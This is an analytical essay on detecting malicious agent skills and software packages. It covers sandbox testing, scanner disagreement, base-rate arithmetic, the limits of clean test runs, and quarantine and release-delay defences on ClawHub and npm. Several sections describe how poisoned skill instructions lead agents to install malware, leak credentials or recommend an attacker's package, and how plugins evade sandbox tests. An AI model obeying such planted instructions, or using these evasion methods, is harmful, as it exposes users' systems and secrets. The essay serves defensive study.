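An agent used each skill in the sandbox for up to five minutes, with instructions to skip any dangerous step and record what it had skipped. Much of the evidence therefore concerned actions that never took place. The system gave the most weight to actions that the monitors observed, less to dangerous instructions that the agent declined, and the least to dangers that the agent mentioned without any basis in the skill's files. Without this weighting, an agent's remark that it had refused to send a password could count as evidence that the skill contained an instruction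 to send one. A group of models then read the evidence and gave a verdict.

The team summarised the results with a measure called F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged skills that really are malicious:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. The complete system flagged 73 skills, of which 68 were malicious, so its precision was 93%. Its recall was 85%, because it caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills. These give an F1 of 0.89.

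| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's files only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Files and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Files and sandbox record | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Files, static findings and sandbox record | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

The sandbox record made the largest difference, helping the models catch nine more malicious skills and clear 16 more harmless ones. Static findings without a sandbox record made the models less likely to flag skills, so they missed 52 of the 80 malicious ones. Adding the same findings to the sandbox record helped the models catch five more malicious skills with no extra false alarms.

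Existing scanners did much worse on harmless skills. Cisco's scanner, which had caught nearly all the undisguised real attacks in the SkillDetonate study, caught 73 of the 80 malicious skills here but also flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones. A collection of general malware rules also caught 73 but flagged 49 harmless skills. Counting alerts did not help distinguish the two groups, because those rules raised an average of 106 alerts on a harmless skill and 60 on a malicious one. Useful tools tend to contain much code that looks suspicious out of context.

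Truong-Le and colleagues examined one of their false alarms, a skill that looked up research for the user. Its setup instructions downloaded and ran a vendor's installation program, and its code read a key and sent it to the service the key was for. The sandbox evidence scored 27.5, correctly below the threshold of 35 for malicious behavior, and the system had described the installation step as harmless in one of its findings. The models weighed this evidence badly, giving the skill a final score of 92 and calling it malicious.

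The test was small, so with five false alarms among 60 skills, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 18%. The team ran each skill once, and a repeat might give different verdicts. Two-thirds of the skills labeled harmless in the full collection came from a curated list that nobody had checked for malware, so some of the false alarms could be correct. The team kept exact copies of a skill from appearing in both the development and test sets, but not near-copies. Because attackers reuse templates heavily, this may have made the test too easy.

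### Why scanners flag different skills

Scanners often disagree in ClawHub's own data, so a single flag settles little. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. VirusTotal checks files against known malware, a second scanner looks for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a model to judge whether a skill's instructions and powers are risky. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, but only one scanner flagged 81.9% of those. All three flagged just 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total.

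Much of this disagreement arises because SkillSpector flagged almost half the marketplace, while the other two scanners each flagged 7–8% or less, so most of its flags could not have had a match. SkillSpector accounts for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged. But the other two scanners rarely agreed with each other either. Of the about 9,070 skills that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 586.

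Koc and colleagues attribute this to the scanners checking for different things. A skill may have ordinary instructions even though one of its files contains a known virus, and a skill with no malware may still give an agent far too much freedom. One skill rated clean got SkillSpector's maximum risk score of 100 because it copies a user's meeting notes to local files using the user's existing login. Its description disclosed this, so the score was a fair measure of exposure but not evidence of malice.

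The study also reports that SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills that ClawHub's automated review labeled malicious, whereas VirusTotal flagged 150. SkillSpector had no result for the other 192, so its low count is almost no evidence of how well it detects malicious skills. The labels also came from a model, not human reviewers, so the study can measure how often the scanners disagree but not which of them was right.

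Sandbox tests and static scans often disagree. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, the two methods together flagged 336 skills as threats, but both flagged only 11 of the same ones. The sandbox flagged 33 that the static scan did not, but it reported only three types of threat, and the researchers already knew that two of those types caused false alarms.

A marketplace has to consider what each flag is evidence of. Blocking only the plugins that several tests flag would miss most of what any one test detects, and blocking every flagged plugin would remove half the catalogue. A match with known malware can justify an immediate block, while a warning about broad access is a reason to check the description to see whether the plugin needs that access. ClawHub's review makes a similar distinction between malicious skills and suspicious ones, which users should look at before trusting. It rated 0.3% of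 the skills malicious and 37.8% suspicious.

### Why most flags are wrong when malicious plugins are rare

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common malicious plugins are, as well as on the quality of the test. More than half of the plugins in Truong-Le and colleagues' test set were malicious, a far higher share than in a real marketplace. Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 uploads, of which 1% are malicious, and the test performs as it did on that set, with 85% recall and a false-positive rate of 8.3% (5 in 60).

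Of the 100 malicious uploads, the test catches 85 and misses 15. Of the 9,900 harmless ones, it wrongly flags 825. That makes 910 flags, of which 85 are correct, a precision of about 9%. The same test had a precision of 93% in the experiment.

In general, if *b* is the share of uploads that are malicious, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then:

share of flags that are right = *br* ÷ (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

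| Malicious share of 10,000 uploads | Caught | Missed | Harmless uploads flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 14 | 2 | 832 | 2% |
| 1% | 85 | 15 | 825 | 9% |
| 10% | 850 | 150 | 750 | 53% |

Which row applies depends on the marketplace and the time. Koi's audit during the ClawHavoc campaign found that about 12% of ClawHub's skills were malicious. By 20 April, when the marketplace was far larger, *From Instructions to Exploits* confirmed 627 malicious skills among 66,157, just under 1%. Chen and colleagues found that 0.5% of their SkillsMP sample was malicious, counting only skills that mishandled credentials. Liu and colleagues found the lowest rate, 0.16%, which they regard as a minimum. They confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 on SkillsMP and one other catalogue. So 1% is a reasonable guess for an ordinary month and 10% for a marketplace under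 attack.

A lower false-positive rate makes flags much more reliable. With SkillDetonate's benchmark results of 97% recall and 2% false positives, about a third of flags would be correct if 1% of plugins were malicious. The share was close to that in *From Instructions to Exploits*, where automated analysis flagged 2,473 skills and later checks confirmed 627 of them, or about one in four.

The calculation also treats every plugin as either malicious or harmless, and some of the 825 false alarms would be careless plugins that needed fixing. In Chen and colleagues' study, only 6% of the flagged skills were malicious, but 36% were malicious or careless. More of the flags are therefore useful if the marketplace is looking for mistakes as well as attacks.

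Testing in stages can also raise the share of flags that are correct. Liu and colleagues began with a lightweight static scan, which narrowed 98,380 skills to 4,287. The confirmed malicious share rose from 0.16% of the full collection to 3.7% of the skills that reached the sandbox, and then to 21% of those that reached human reviewers. Flags at later stages are more likely to be correct because attacks are more common among the skills being tested. However, a malicious skill that the first scan misses never reaches the more thorough sandbox test.

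### Whether new publishers are riskier

A marketplace could likewise test riskier publishers harder. Suppose that new publishers account for 1,000 of the 10,000 uploads but 90 of the 100 malicious ones. If the marketplace tested only those 1,000, it would catch about 77 malicious plugins and wrongly flag 76 harmless ones. Testing every upload would catch 85 malicious plugins, eight more, but would also raise about 750 more false alarms. If new publishers were no riskier than others, however, their 1,000 uploads would contain only ten malicious plugins, and the marketplace would miss at least 90 by testing them alone.

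The argument thus depends on how much riskier new publishers are, and there seems to be no published comparison of malicious uploads from new and established accounts. The existing evidence is indirect and shows that a few accounts published most known malicious skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites an analysis that attributed at least 1,184 malicious ClawHub skills to twelve accounts, one of which published 677. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, two accounts published 88% of the confirmed malicious skills, close to the 81% that Guo and colleagues found in their collection.

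This concentration is a good reason to limit how much an unproven account can publish, but it doesn't show that the accounts were new. It also suggests that very few new publishers are malicious, even if many malicious plugins come from new publishers. ClawHub gains thousands of honest newcomers for every dozen attackers, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that nothing set the twelve accounts apart from legitimate new ones in advance.

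*A Large-scale Fine-grained Analysis of Packages in Open-Source Software Ecosystems* (2024), a study of ordinary software packages, found that the accounts behind malicious packages were no longer active. Attackers may have created each account for one campaign and then abandoned it, or registries may have banned the attackers after finding them.

A plugin's popularity gives another rough indication, since new publishers rarely have popular plugins. On ClawHub, *Beyond Maliciousness* found signs of threat in 4.6% of skills in the least-downloaded group and 2.0% in the most-downloaded group. It found no such trend on the other marketplace it studied, which records stars instead of downloads. The ClawHub difference is only about twofold, compared with roughly 81-fold in the example above.

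Established accounts aren't always safe, because attackers can take them over. According to OpenSourceMalware's *The software supply chain malware landscape January May 2026*, such takeovers became more frequent in early 2026, although most newly discovered malicious packages came from other kinds of attack.

The best reason to expect more malicious uploads from new accounts is that an attacker whose account is banned must open a new one or steal an old one to continue, and opening one is usually easier. The difference is probably large enough to justify testing new publishers more thoroughly, but not to justify exempting established ones.

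### The cost of false flags

Someone has to review every plugin that a test flags. *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022) reports that developers published around 100,000 package versions on npm in a single week in 2021. A test with a false-positive rate of 8.3% would produce more than 8,000 false alarms at that weekly volume. If each took ten minutes to clear, the work would occupy about 35 people full time. Skill marketplaces are still much smaller. With 500 submissions a day, the same test would produce about 40 false alarms, roughly a day's work for one person.

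Registries have often had fewer people than this. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2023) reports that PyPI, the main registry for Python, had one person on call to deal with a rush of malware over a weekend. When tests flag plugins faster than people can review them, the registry has to let some through without review or keep honest publishers waiting.

False alarms also make real warnings less effective. Koc and colleagues cite earlier research in which software engineers routinely ignored or suppressed scanner warnings. ClawHub's users may well do the same if more than a third of its skills are rated suspicious.

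False alarms most affect publishers whose honest work resembles an attack, such as the makers of password managers and security-testing tools. They could trigger the same alarm with every new version. GitHub, which owns npm, now has a procedure for these packages, which npm calls dual-use. *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* introduced the procedure along with a malware scan before release.

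A publisher of a dual-use package adds a field to the package's description file and includes a text file named DISCLOSURE, which explains which functions might look malicious and what their legitimate uses are. GitHub's review team reads the DISCLOSURE file when it examines the package. The declaration doesn't guarantee publication and may lead to additional scanning, and later versions can't drop it. The publisher must also use a release method that enforces two-factor authentication, which makes it harder for somebody with a stolen password to publish a dangerous update.

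When the scan blocks a package, the publisher may receive a notice and can appeal. GitHub may also act against the publisher's account, depending on how serious the finding is and how confident GitHub is in it. This is close to the graduated response needed to deal with both careless and malicious publishers.

An attacker can also write a plausible disclosure, so the file is weak evidence of honesty, but it gives reviewers specific claims to check. If the publisher of the backup plugin discloses that the plugin reads a storage key and uploads files to the user's own account, a sandbox test can confirm both. A second upload to another server would then contradict the publisher's written statement and be much harder to explain as an oversight. The tool lists in agent skills could serve the same purpose, but they have no entry for credentials and nobody checks them.

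## What a clean test run cannot show

A plugin that does nothing harmful in a sandbox test is probably safe, mainly because most plugins are harmless to begin with. The test itself adds less than it seems to. Anyone who reasons "it did nothing harmful in the sandbox, so it is safe to install" is assuming four things:

1. The run reached every behavior the plugin has.
2. The sandbox resembled the conditions in which people will use the plugin.
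3. The plugin did not act differently because somebody was testing it.
4. Any harm would have appeared in the record.

The reasoning also depends on users installing the same files that the tester ran, which they don't always do. If any of the four assumptions is false, a malicious plugin can pass the test.

### Instructions the agent doesn't follow

Ji and colleagues examined every real attack that SkillDetonate missed to find out why. In most cases, the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't carry it out. It might have skipped a step to download and run a program, or decided that the instruction's condition didn't apply. SkillDetonate checks only what happens during the run, so it didn't flag these attacks.

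Suppose the calendar plugin's instructions tell the agent to install a "sync helper" before first use, and the helper is malware. The tester's agent finds that it can read the calendar without the helper, so it writes the summary without installing it, and the test record is clean. A user's agent that follows instructions more literally would install the helper.

The result of a sandbox test therefore depends partly on the agent the tester chose. An agent that is good at ignoring bad instructions produces cleaner records, but the plugin is just as dangerous to people whose agents follow them. Ji and colleagues fairly describe this as a limit of coverage rather than of the detector, since SkillDetonate reliably records and judges whatever the agent does. Even so, a marketplace that relied on the test would have published the skill.

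Even without refusals, one run exercises only part of what a plugin can do. *Beyond Maliciousness* judged from their files that half the skills it studied could run commands, but the sandbox recorded only 518 skills, about one in twelve, doing so. Even that figure may reflect the agent's behavior more than the skills', since the agent also runs commands without a skill.

The same study gives a clearer example, found during a check for things the scanner had missed. A family of skills includes a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration. No other file in those skills mentions the script, so the agent never ran it in the sandbox. A user might still run it by hand, and a tester could find it only by reading the files.

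Test runs also miss behavior that occurs after the time limit. A small share of the malicious skills that SkillDetonate missed ran past its limit of 900 seconds per skill. Truong-Le and colleagues, who ran each skill once, briefly, warn that a benign result doesn't prove a skill is harmless.

### Missing servers and accounts

SkillDetonate's other misses came from things the sandbox lacked. Some skills needed a working server, an API key or an account that the team had not set up. If the attacker's server no longer answered, the skill did nothing that the monitors could detect.

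Defunct attacker servers may make SkillDetonate look less effective than it would be in practice. Its evaluation used skills from attacks that other researchers had already exposed, whereas a marketplace tests a new upload while the attacker's server is presumably still running. Missing accounts are a more lasting problem, because no tester has an account with every service. A plugin for a company's accounting software, for example, may do nothing of interest until it can log in.

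Safety measures can also make a sandbox less realistic. The sandbox in *Beyond Maliciousness* had no open connection to the internet, which protected outsiders from malicious skills. Three runs still produced attempts to send data out that the researchers classified as theft. But a skill that had to download something first would probably have stopped before doing any harm. SkillDetonate allows connections, but it hides ordinary files outside the skill's folder. A plugin designed to steal contracts or photographs would find none unless the tester had listed them as sensitive.

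### Behavior that depends on the date, the place or the test

Honest plugins often behave differently depending on the date or place. The calendar plugin might add a monthly report on the first of the month, or use a different list of public holidays in each country. A malicious plugin can use the same kinds of condition to do harm only after a certain date, in a certain country or at a certain company. A test under any other conditions records only the harmless behavior, so testers can't tell from the record that the plugin does anything else.

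A plugin's harmful behavior can also depend on whether the plugin is being tested. Sandboxes differ from people's own computers in many small ways, and ordinary malware has long been written to check for signs of a test and do nothing harmful if it finds any.

Ji and colleagues expect agent skills to make this problem worse, because a skill can state its conditions in prose and leave the agent to decide whether they apply. A reviewer who finds a date in a program can change the sandbox's clock and run the program again, but a vaguely worded condition doesn't give the reviewer specific values to try.

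So far, this kind of hiding is probably less common among skills than harmful instructions that agents ignore. Ji and colleagues did not list it as a separate cause of SkillDetonate's misses, although some of the conditions the agent judged false could be examples of it. Attackers have little reason to hide from sandbox tests while marketplaces such as ClawHub rely on static scans, but that would change if sandbox tests became routine. Truong-Le and colleagues did not test skills built to evade their system, so their recall of 85% may not hold against a publisher who knows a test is coming.

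### Harm that comes later, through advice

Some attacks leave nothing suspicious for a sandbox to record. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes skills that steer a coding agent towards a software package chosen by an attacker. A developer asks for an ordinary program, and the agent writes one that works but depends on the attacker's package. The harm begins when the developer installs that package, which could be days after the agent recommended it.

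In the sandbox, the agent reads a skill and writes a file of code. It touches no secrets, and it installs nothing unless the task calls for it. The attacker's package may not exist yet. Language models sometimes recommend packages that nobody has created, and an attacker can register one of those names later.

The team measured the attack by the share of ordinary coding requests for which the agent included the attacker's package in its code, installation commands or list of required packages. They reported high rates across several open models. Skill scanners and AI models acting as auditors both had trouble detecting the altered skills. The experiments ended when the agent recommended the package, so they don't show how many developers would install it. The models tested included small ones such as Phi-4-mini, and the strongest agents may be harder to steer.

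A tester could check whether a skill changes which packages an agent chooses by giving the agent the same coding requests with and without the skill. But many honest coding skills exist to make an agent prefer particular packages, so a difference would prove little. The tester would also have to find out who publishes each package and whether it deserves trust, which the sandbox record doesn't show.

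The commission-earning financial-advice skill that Unit 42 found on ClawHub presents the same difficulty, since biased advice breaks neither of SkillDetonate's rules. Ji and colleagues' benchmark also excludes attacks that work by deceiving people, so SkillDetonate's 97% recall on it doesn't cover such attacks.

### Why no checker can always be right

Better testing would catch more of these cases, but no program can catch them all. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved this for viruses, which Cohen defined as programs that infect other programs. The argument runs as follows:

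1. Suppose that somebody has a perfect checker, which always says correctly whether a program is a virus.
2. Now write a program that contains the checker and begins by running it on the program itself.
3. If the checker answers "virus", the program stops without infecting anything. It is not a virus, so the checker was wrong.
4. If the checker answers "not a virus", the program infects other programs. It is a virus, so the checker was wrong again.

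Both possible answers are wrong, so a perfect checker can't exist.

*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) explains that similar arguments apply to almost any interesting behavior of a program, malicious or not. Running the program doesn't avoid the problem, because a tester who watches it for any fixed number of steps, even a million, can't rule out that it will do something new on the next one.

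Cohen also considered detecting viruses by their behavior. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, can produce a new version of itself and so fits Cohen's definition of a virus. Whether it does this depends on its input, so a checker would have to judge that input by its appearance to predict the behavior. Cohen had already shown that no checker can always do that correctly.

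The proof shows only that every checker must be wrong about some programs. A checker can still be right about nearly all the programs that people actually write. Cohen pointed out that for any particular virus, some method can detect it, and he suggested tolerating some misses and false alarms in order to catch many viruses. The proof also doesn't prevent a marketplace from rejecting everything it doesn't understand. Rejecting every plugin would keep out all malicious ones, but such a checker would be useless to honest publishers.

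As Evans notes, the result also doesn't rule out containing a suspicious program by modifying it so that it can't do certain things. A calendar plugin with no access to a password can't steal it, even if a checker misclassified the plugin.

Ji and colleagues cite this impossibility result to explain why no sandbox can guarantee that it has triggered every hidden behavior. The result is a good reason not to promise perfect detection, but it doesn't explain testers' current errors well. SkillDetonate's known misses came from an uncooperative agent, missing services and short runs, which are all problems that testers can reduce.

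### What repeated clean runs establish

Many clean runs are stronger evidence that a plugin is safe than a single one. If a plugin does harm in a share *p* of its runs, and the outcome of one run doesn't affect another, the chance that a single run is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a series of *n* clean runs would have only a 5% chance of happening:

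(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have performed a series of more than 30 operations without a complication. The exact equation is better for shorter series, and I have used it in the table below.

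| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the chance of harm per run | Chance of missing harm that occurs once in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 63% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 45% | 99.5% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The studies of skills mostly fall in the top three rows. *Beyond Maliciousness* ran most skills once, and Liu, Chen and colleagues ran theirs three to five times. Even after 300 clean runs, a plugin could still do harm in 1% of uses. A plugin that does harm once in 1,000 runs on average has a 74% chance of completing all 300 without doing any, yet it would do harm about 100 times in 100,000 uses.

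Testing at that level would take a lot of machine time. At SkillDetonate's speed, 300 runs of one skill take almost 13 hours. Running every skill on ClawHub 300 times would take a hundred machines about a year.

The formula limits the chance of harm only under the conditions tested, so the bound means little unless the runs also resemble real use. If a plugin is set to cause harm only from a date next month, all the runs this afternoon will be clean, whether the tester does 300 or 3,000.

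The bound can also be too pessimistic, because it ignores everything known before the test. After one clean run it is 95%, but this does not mean that the plugin is probably harmful. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends including all available information.

For plugins, that information includes how rare attacks are. In the earlier example of 10,000 uploads, of which 1% are malicious, 15 malicious plugins and 9,075 harmless ones pass the test, so about one in 600 of the plugins that pass is malicious, compared with one in 100 before the test. The improvement is this large only if new attacks are at least as easy to detect as the known ones used to measure recall. If a publisher has designed a plugin to pass the test, a clean result is much weaker evidence that the plugin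 is harmless.

### A check of 140 skills rated benign

The same formula applies when a person checks a sample of plugins instead of running one plugin repeatedly. To find out how many threats its scanner had missed, *Beyond Maliciousness* drew 140 skills at random from the 5,971 that the scanner had rated benign. Reviewers read every file in each skill without seeing one another's conclusions. The lead reviewer then checked any claim of a missed threat against the files and rejected two plausible ones. In one, the supposed device fingerprint was a random identifier generated on the user's own machine.

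None of the 140 benign-rated skills was a missed threat. By the rule of three (3/140), the 95% upper bound on the share of benign-rated skills that are really threats is about 2.1%.

This result is useful, but the 2.1% is a share of the skills rated benign, not a share of all threats. It allows for up to about 126 missed threats among the 5,971 skills rated benign. The scanner flagged 338 skills, and even if every flag was correct, missing 126 threats would put recall at about 73%. The true number of missed threats could also be zero.

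The bound also depends on what the reviewers could detect. They could recognise a harmful instruction in a file, but they couldn't tell from the files what an outside server might send later. The study left out the most popular skills and those that hardly anyone used, so the bound may not apply to a whole marketplace.

### Ways to strengthen a clean result

Testers can make the sandbox more like a real computer, for example by adding bait suited to each skill, which greatly improved SkillSentry's detection. Ji and colleagues also recommend simulated services and a shared, standard environment for testing skills, like those malware analysts already use. But testers can only simulate services whose responses are predictable, and only the attacker knows what the attacker's own server would send.

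Repeating a test can change the verdict. The repeat scans for *Beyond Maliciousness* flagged two skills that had first been rated benign. Repeated runs help most when the tester varies the request, the date, the files and the agent, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Ten conditions that can each be true or false give 1,024 combinations, and trying each one once at SkillDetonate's speed would take more than 43 hours.

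Ji and colleagues propose training a special agent to follow every branch of a skill's instructions, including those an ordinary agent ignores. This seems the most promising of their suggestions because it addresses the most common cause of SkillDetonate's misses, but it could increase false alarms. For example, a legitimate file-cleaning skill may include an instruction to delete a whole folder if the user confirms. An agent that followed that branch without confirmation would make the skill look destructive. The agent would still need the right accounts and servers, and "every branch" has no clear meaning when the conditions are loosely worded.

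Another approach is to run the same program in several environments and look for differences. *BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) did this with Windows malware, running each sample at the same time on three virtual analysis systems and on a physical computer with no monitoring software inside it. It tracked activity on the physical computer by comparing the disk before and after the run and recording network traffic from outside. A sample that was active there but quiet on the virtual systems had probably detected them.

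For each virtual system, BareCloud calculated a distance from 0 to 1 between the sample's behavior there and its behavior on the physical computer. The overall score was the square root of the average squared distance, and BareCloud flagged samples that scored above 0.84. On 230 samples that the team had classified by hand, this threshold produced no false alarms but caught only 40% of the evasive malware. A threshold of 0.70 caught more than half, and over 98% of its flags were correct.

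The team then used the stricter threshold on 110,005 samples and flagged 5,835 as evasive. Of these, 2,530 made lasting changes on the physical computer but none on the three virtual systems. If recall was again 40%, the real number of evasive samples was closer to 14,500. The team had deliberately included samples that showed little activity in an earlier test, so these figures don't give the rate of evasion in malware generally.

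A program can also behave differently on two machines for innocent reasons. It may choose a random file name, need software that one machine lacks, or get a different answer from a server. Kirat and colleagues reduced these differences by giving all the machines the same software and similar network responses. Agent plugins are harder to compare because an agent can take different steps on two runs of the same task, even on the same machine. A tester would need several runs in each environment to separate the agent's variation from the plugin's.

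Comparison also works only if the harm appears in at least one environment. Kirat and colleagues acknowledge that BareCloud could not observe malware that waited longer than the test lasted. A plugin that does nothing harmful until next month would look equally clean on all four machines.

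## Quarantine for new releases

A test can't protect anyone who installs a plugin before the result arrives. When ClawHub began scanning skills in February 2026, OpenClaw started each scan only after publication. Quarantine prevents these early installs by holding back a new release until its test is finished.

If a release is held until it passes a check, the hold protects users only as well as the check detects malware. A waiting period ends even if nobody has looked at the release, so it depends on someone finding the malware first.

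### ClawHub's hold on pending releases

ClawHub now checks releases before it publishes them. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub stores each upload as pending and runs automated security checks on those exact files. Users and agents can't find, install or download the release until it passes. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out, ClawHub doesn't publish it.

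Treating a timeout as a failure protects users, because otherwise a broken scanner would let everything through, but it can also hold up honest publishers. ClawHub's automated workflow for publishing packages waits 30 minutes by default and then reports a failure. In one case recorded in OpenClaw's notes on diagnosing scanner faults, a skill timed out even though it was a single file of under 8 kilobytes.

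Two outside scanners, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G, contribute to the check. A.I.G looks for vulnerability patterns in a skill's instructions. Neither scanner can block a release by itself. ClawScan then reviews their findings along with the files, and considers whether the skill's name, description and requested access fit its contents. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) describes a version in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 makes this judgement.

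These checks do not include a sandbox test. OpenClaw's documentation still lists only submitted files and metadata as audit material. ClawScan uses a container, but to isolate the scanners and the reviewing model rather than to test skills. A skill will pass if its files look acceptable, regardless of what it would make an agent do.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested several of ClawHub's scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The ranges in the table come from running the same scanner with three different AI models.

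| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own static rules | 7% | 0% |
| SkillSpector with an AI model | 69–94% | 7–22% |
| A.I.G | 80–88% | 7–14% |

ClawHub's own rules miss nearly all harmful skills, but they suit automatic blocking because they raised no false alarms on 591 harmless ones. The other two would block far too many honest publishers if ClawHub acted on their results alone, so the final review is very important.

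That review could also discard correct warnings. A.I.G has its own review stage. In 324 of its 412 misses across the three models, it detected the harmful behavior but then classified it as harmless or irrelevant. Yang and colleagues measured the scanners separately, so their figures don't give the error rate of ClawHub's combined verdict.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners whose results ClawHub displayed in June with two human reviewers, who labeled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' output. Each scanner flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look. Not all of those skills were malicious, and the sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so the result may not hold for the whole marketplace. But it is another reason to treat a pass as fairly weak evidence that a skill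 is safe. The hold keeps anything the check does catch from reaching users.

### npm's scan before release

npm announced a similar hold in July 2026. A new package version typically becomes available about five minutes after upload, or after 15 minutes or more at busy times. Depending on the scan, GitHub then releases the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it.

GitHub was already scanning every version, but only after publication. In April, it reported that developers published more than 30,000 packages a day on npm and that hundreds of them contained malicious code. A person confirmed each detection before the company acted, because even a 1% false-positive rate would disrupt hundreds of honest releases daily. At that rate, if 1% of packages were malicious, about half the flags would be wrong even if the scanner missed nothing.

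In *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*, OpenSourceMalware welcomes the scanning, since a malicious package that nobody can install does no damage. But it criticizes GitHub for not disclosing how the scan works, how much it catches or how often it is wrong. It also infers that blocking must now be automatic, because nobody could review hundreds of detections a day within five minutes each. That is probably true of the clear cases, but uncertain ones can still wait for a person to review them, since a manual hold is one of the three outcomes.

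OpenSourceMalware also argues that five minutes is too short for a meaningful sandbox test. SkillDetonate takes only two and a half minutes per skill, and at that rate 53 machines working around the clock could run 30,000 packages a day. But a run that short would miss anything that starts later, and GitHub didn't indicate in its announcement that it runs packages at all.

npm also lets publishers impose a hold on themselves. Under staged publishing, which GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) introduced, an upload goes into a queue and nobody can install it until one of the package's maintainers explicitly approves it. This helps when a thief has stolen the credentials used for uploading. It does nothing when the publisher is the attacker.

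### Minimum release age

A package manager can enforce a waiting period without a scanner. Developers usually tell it to accept a range of versions of a library, and it picks the newest version in that range. Suppose version 2.4 came out a month ago and version 2.5 two hours ago. A package manager with a minimum release age of seven days compares the release times with the current time, skips 2.5 and installs 2.4.

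The package managers pnpm and Yarn added this setting in September 2025, and npm followed in February 2026. Without it, many organisations adopt releases early. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations studied used at least one library within a day of its release.

In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot, its tool for proposing library updates to developers. Project owners can change the period or switch it off, and updates that fix known security flaws skip it, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The wait applies only to Dependabot's proposals, so a developer or agent who installs a library directly still gets the newest version unless the package manager has its own minimum wait.

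GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains the decision with an attack from September 2025. The attacker tricked one npm maintainer into giving up login details and published harmful versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had over two billion downloads a week. npm removed them after roughly two hours, but update tools can pick up a new version within minutes. GitHub chose three days to outlast most attacks of this kind without delaying updates longer than necessary.

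A wait causes little inconvenience when there is an older version to use instead. A brand-new plugin has no older version, so its first users have to do without it until the wait ends.

### How long malicious releases stay available

A waiting period keeps a malicious release from users only if the release is removed before the period ends. Otherwise, the wait just shortens the time in which users can install it. For malware that survives for 60 days, a seven-day wait leaves 53 days of exposure.

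GitHub cites *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, a review of 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers, or in a few cases maintainers or bugs, made widely used software harmful to its users. The review estimates how long each malicious release stayed available. A seven-day wait would probably have blocked 11 of the 21, shortened the exposure in two more, and done little about the other eight.

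The individual times also allow a rough estimate of what shorter waits would have achieved, though some are too vague or too close to the limit to classify.

| Waiting period | Incidents clearly blocked | Too close to call |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 5 | 1 |
| 1 day | 6 | 2 |
| 3 days | 8 | 2 |
| 7 days | 11 | 0 |

A short quarantine provides much of the benefit. Datadog calculates that a 12-hour quarantine would have stopped the spread of both the axios attack of March 2026 and the s1ngularity attack of August 2025, though it recommends a week. These times are approximate. Datadog says the s1ngularity packages were live for about four hours, while the review gives about a day.

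Some of the eight failures were long infiltrations. The attacker who compromised XZ Utils, a compression tool, spent two years earning trust as a maintainer, and the malicious code in the event-stream package went unnoticed for about two months. Four other incidents didn't involve a package from a registry, and one was an ordinary bug. If those five are excluded, the wait would have blocked 11 of the remaining 16.

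However, the review covers incidents that developers were likely to have heard of, rather than a random sample. These incidents mostly involved popular software. Many people watch a popular package, so they tend to notice a bad version quickly. Malware that nobody has found can't appear in the review. OpenSourceMalware gives a much wider range for npm, from six minutes to six weeks.

Most agent skills get far less attention than axios. Xiong and Zhang found that about 78% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment. Skills also tend to do their damage when they are used, and Datadog warns that code that doesn't run at installation takes longer to discover. The figure of 11 out of 21 is therefore probably too optimistic for skills. A marketplace that quarantines skills should at least repeat the scan just before release.

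### Who finds the malware if everyone waits

Waiting to install a new release seems to work only if other people install it sooner. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that users who don't wait become unpaid testers who get hacked so that others can be warned. If everyone waited seven days, the first users might be hacked on the eighth day instead.

But researchers and scanners can examine a release without becoming victims. They can start as soon as a registry makes the files public, and a user's waiting period doesn't delay them. Even the essay that makes the objection says automated scanners are getting good and would benefit from more time.

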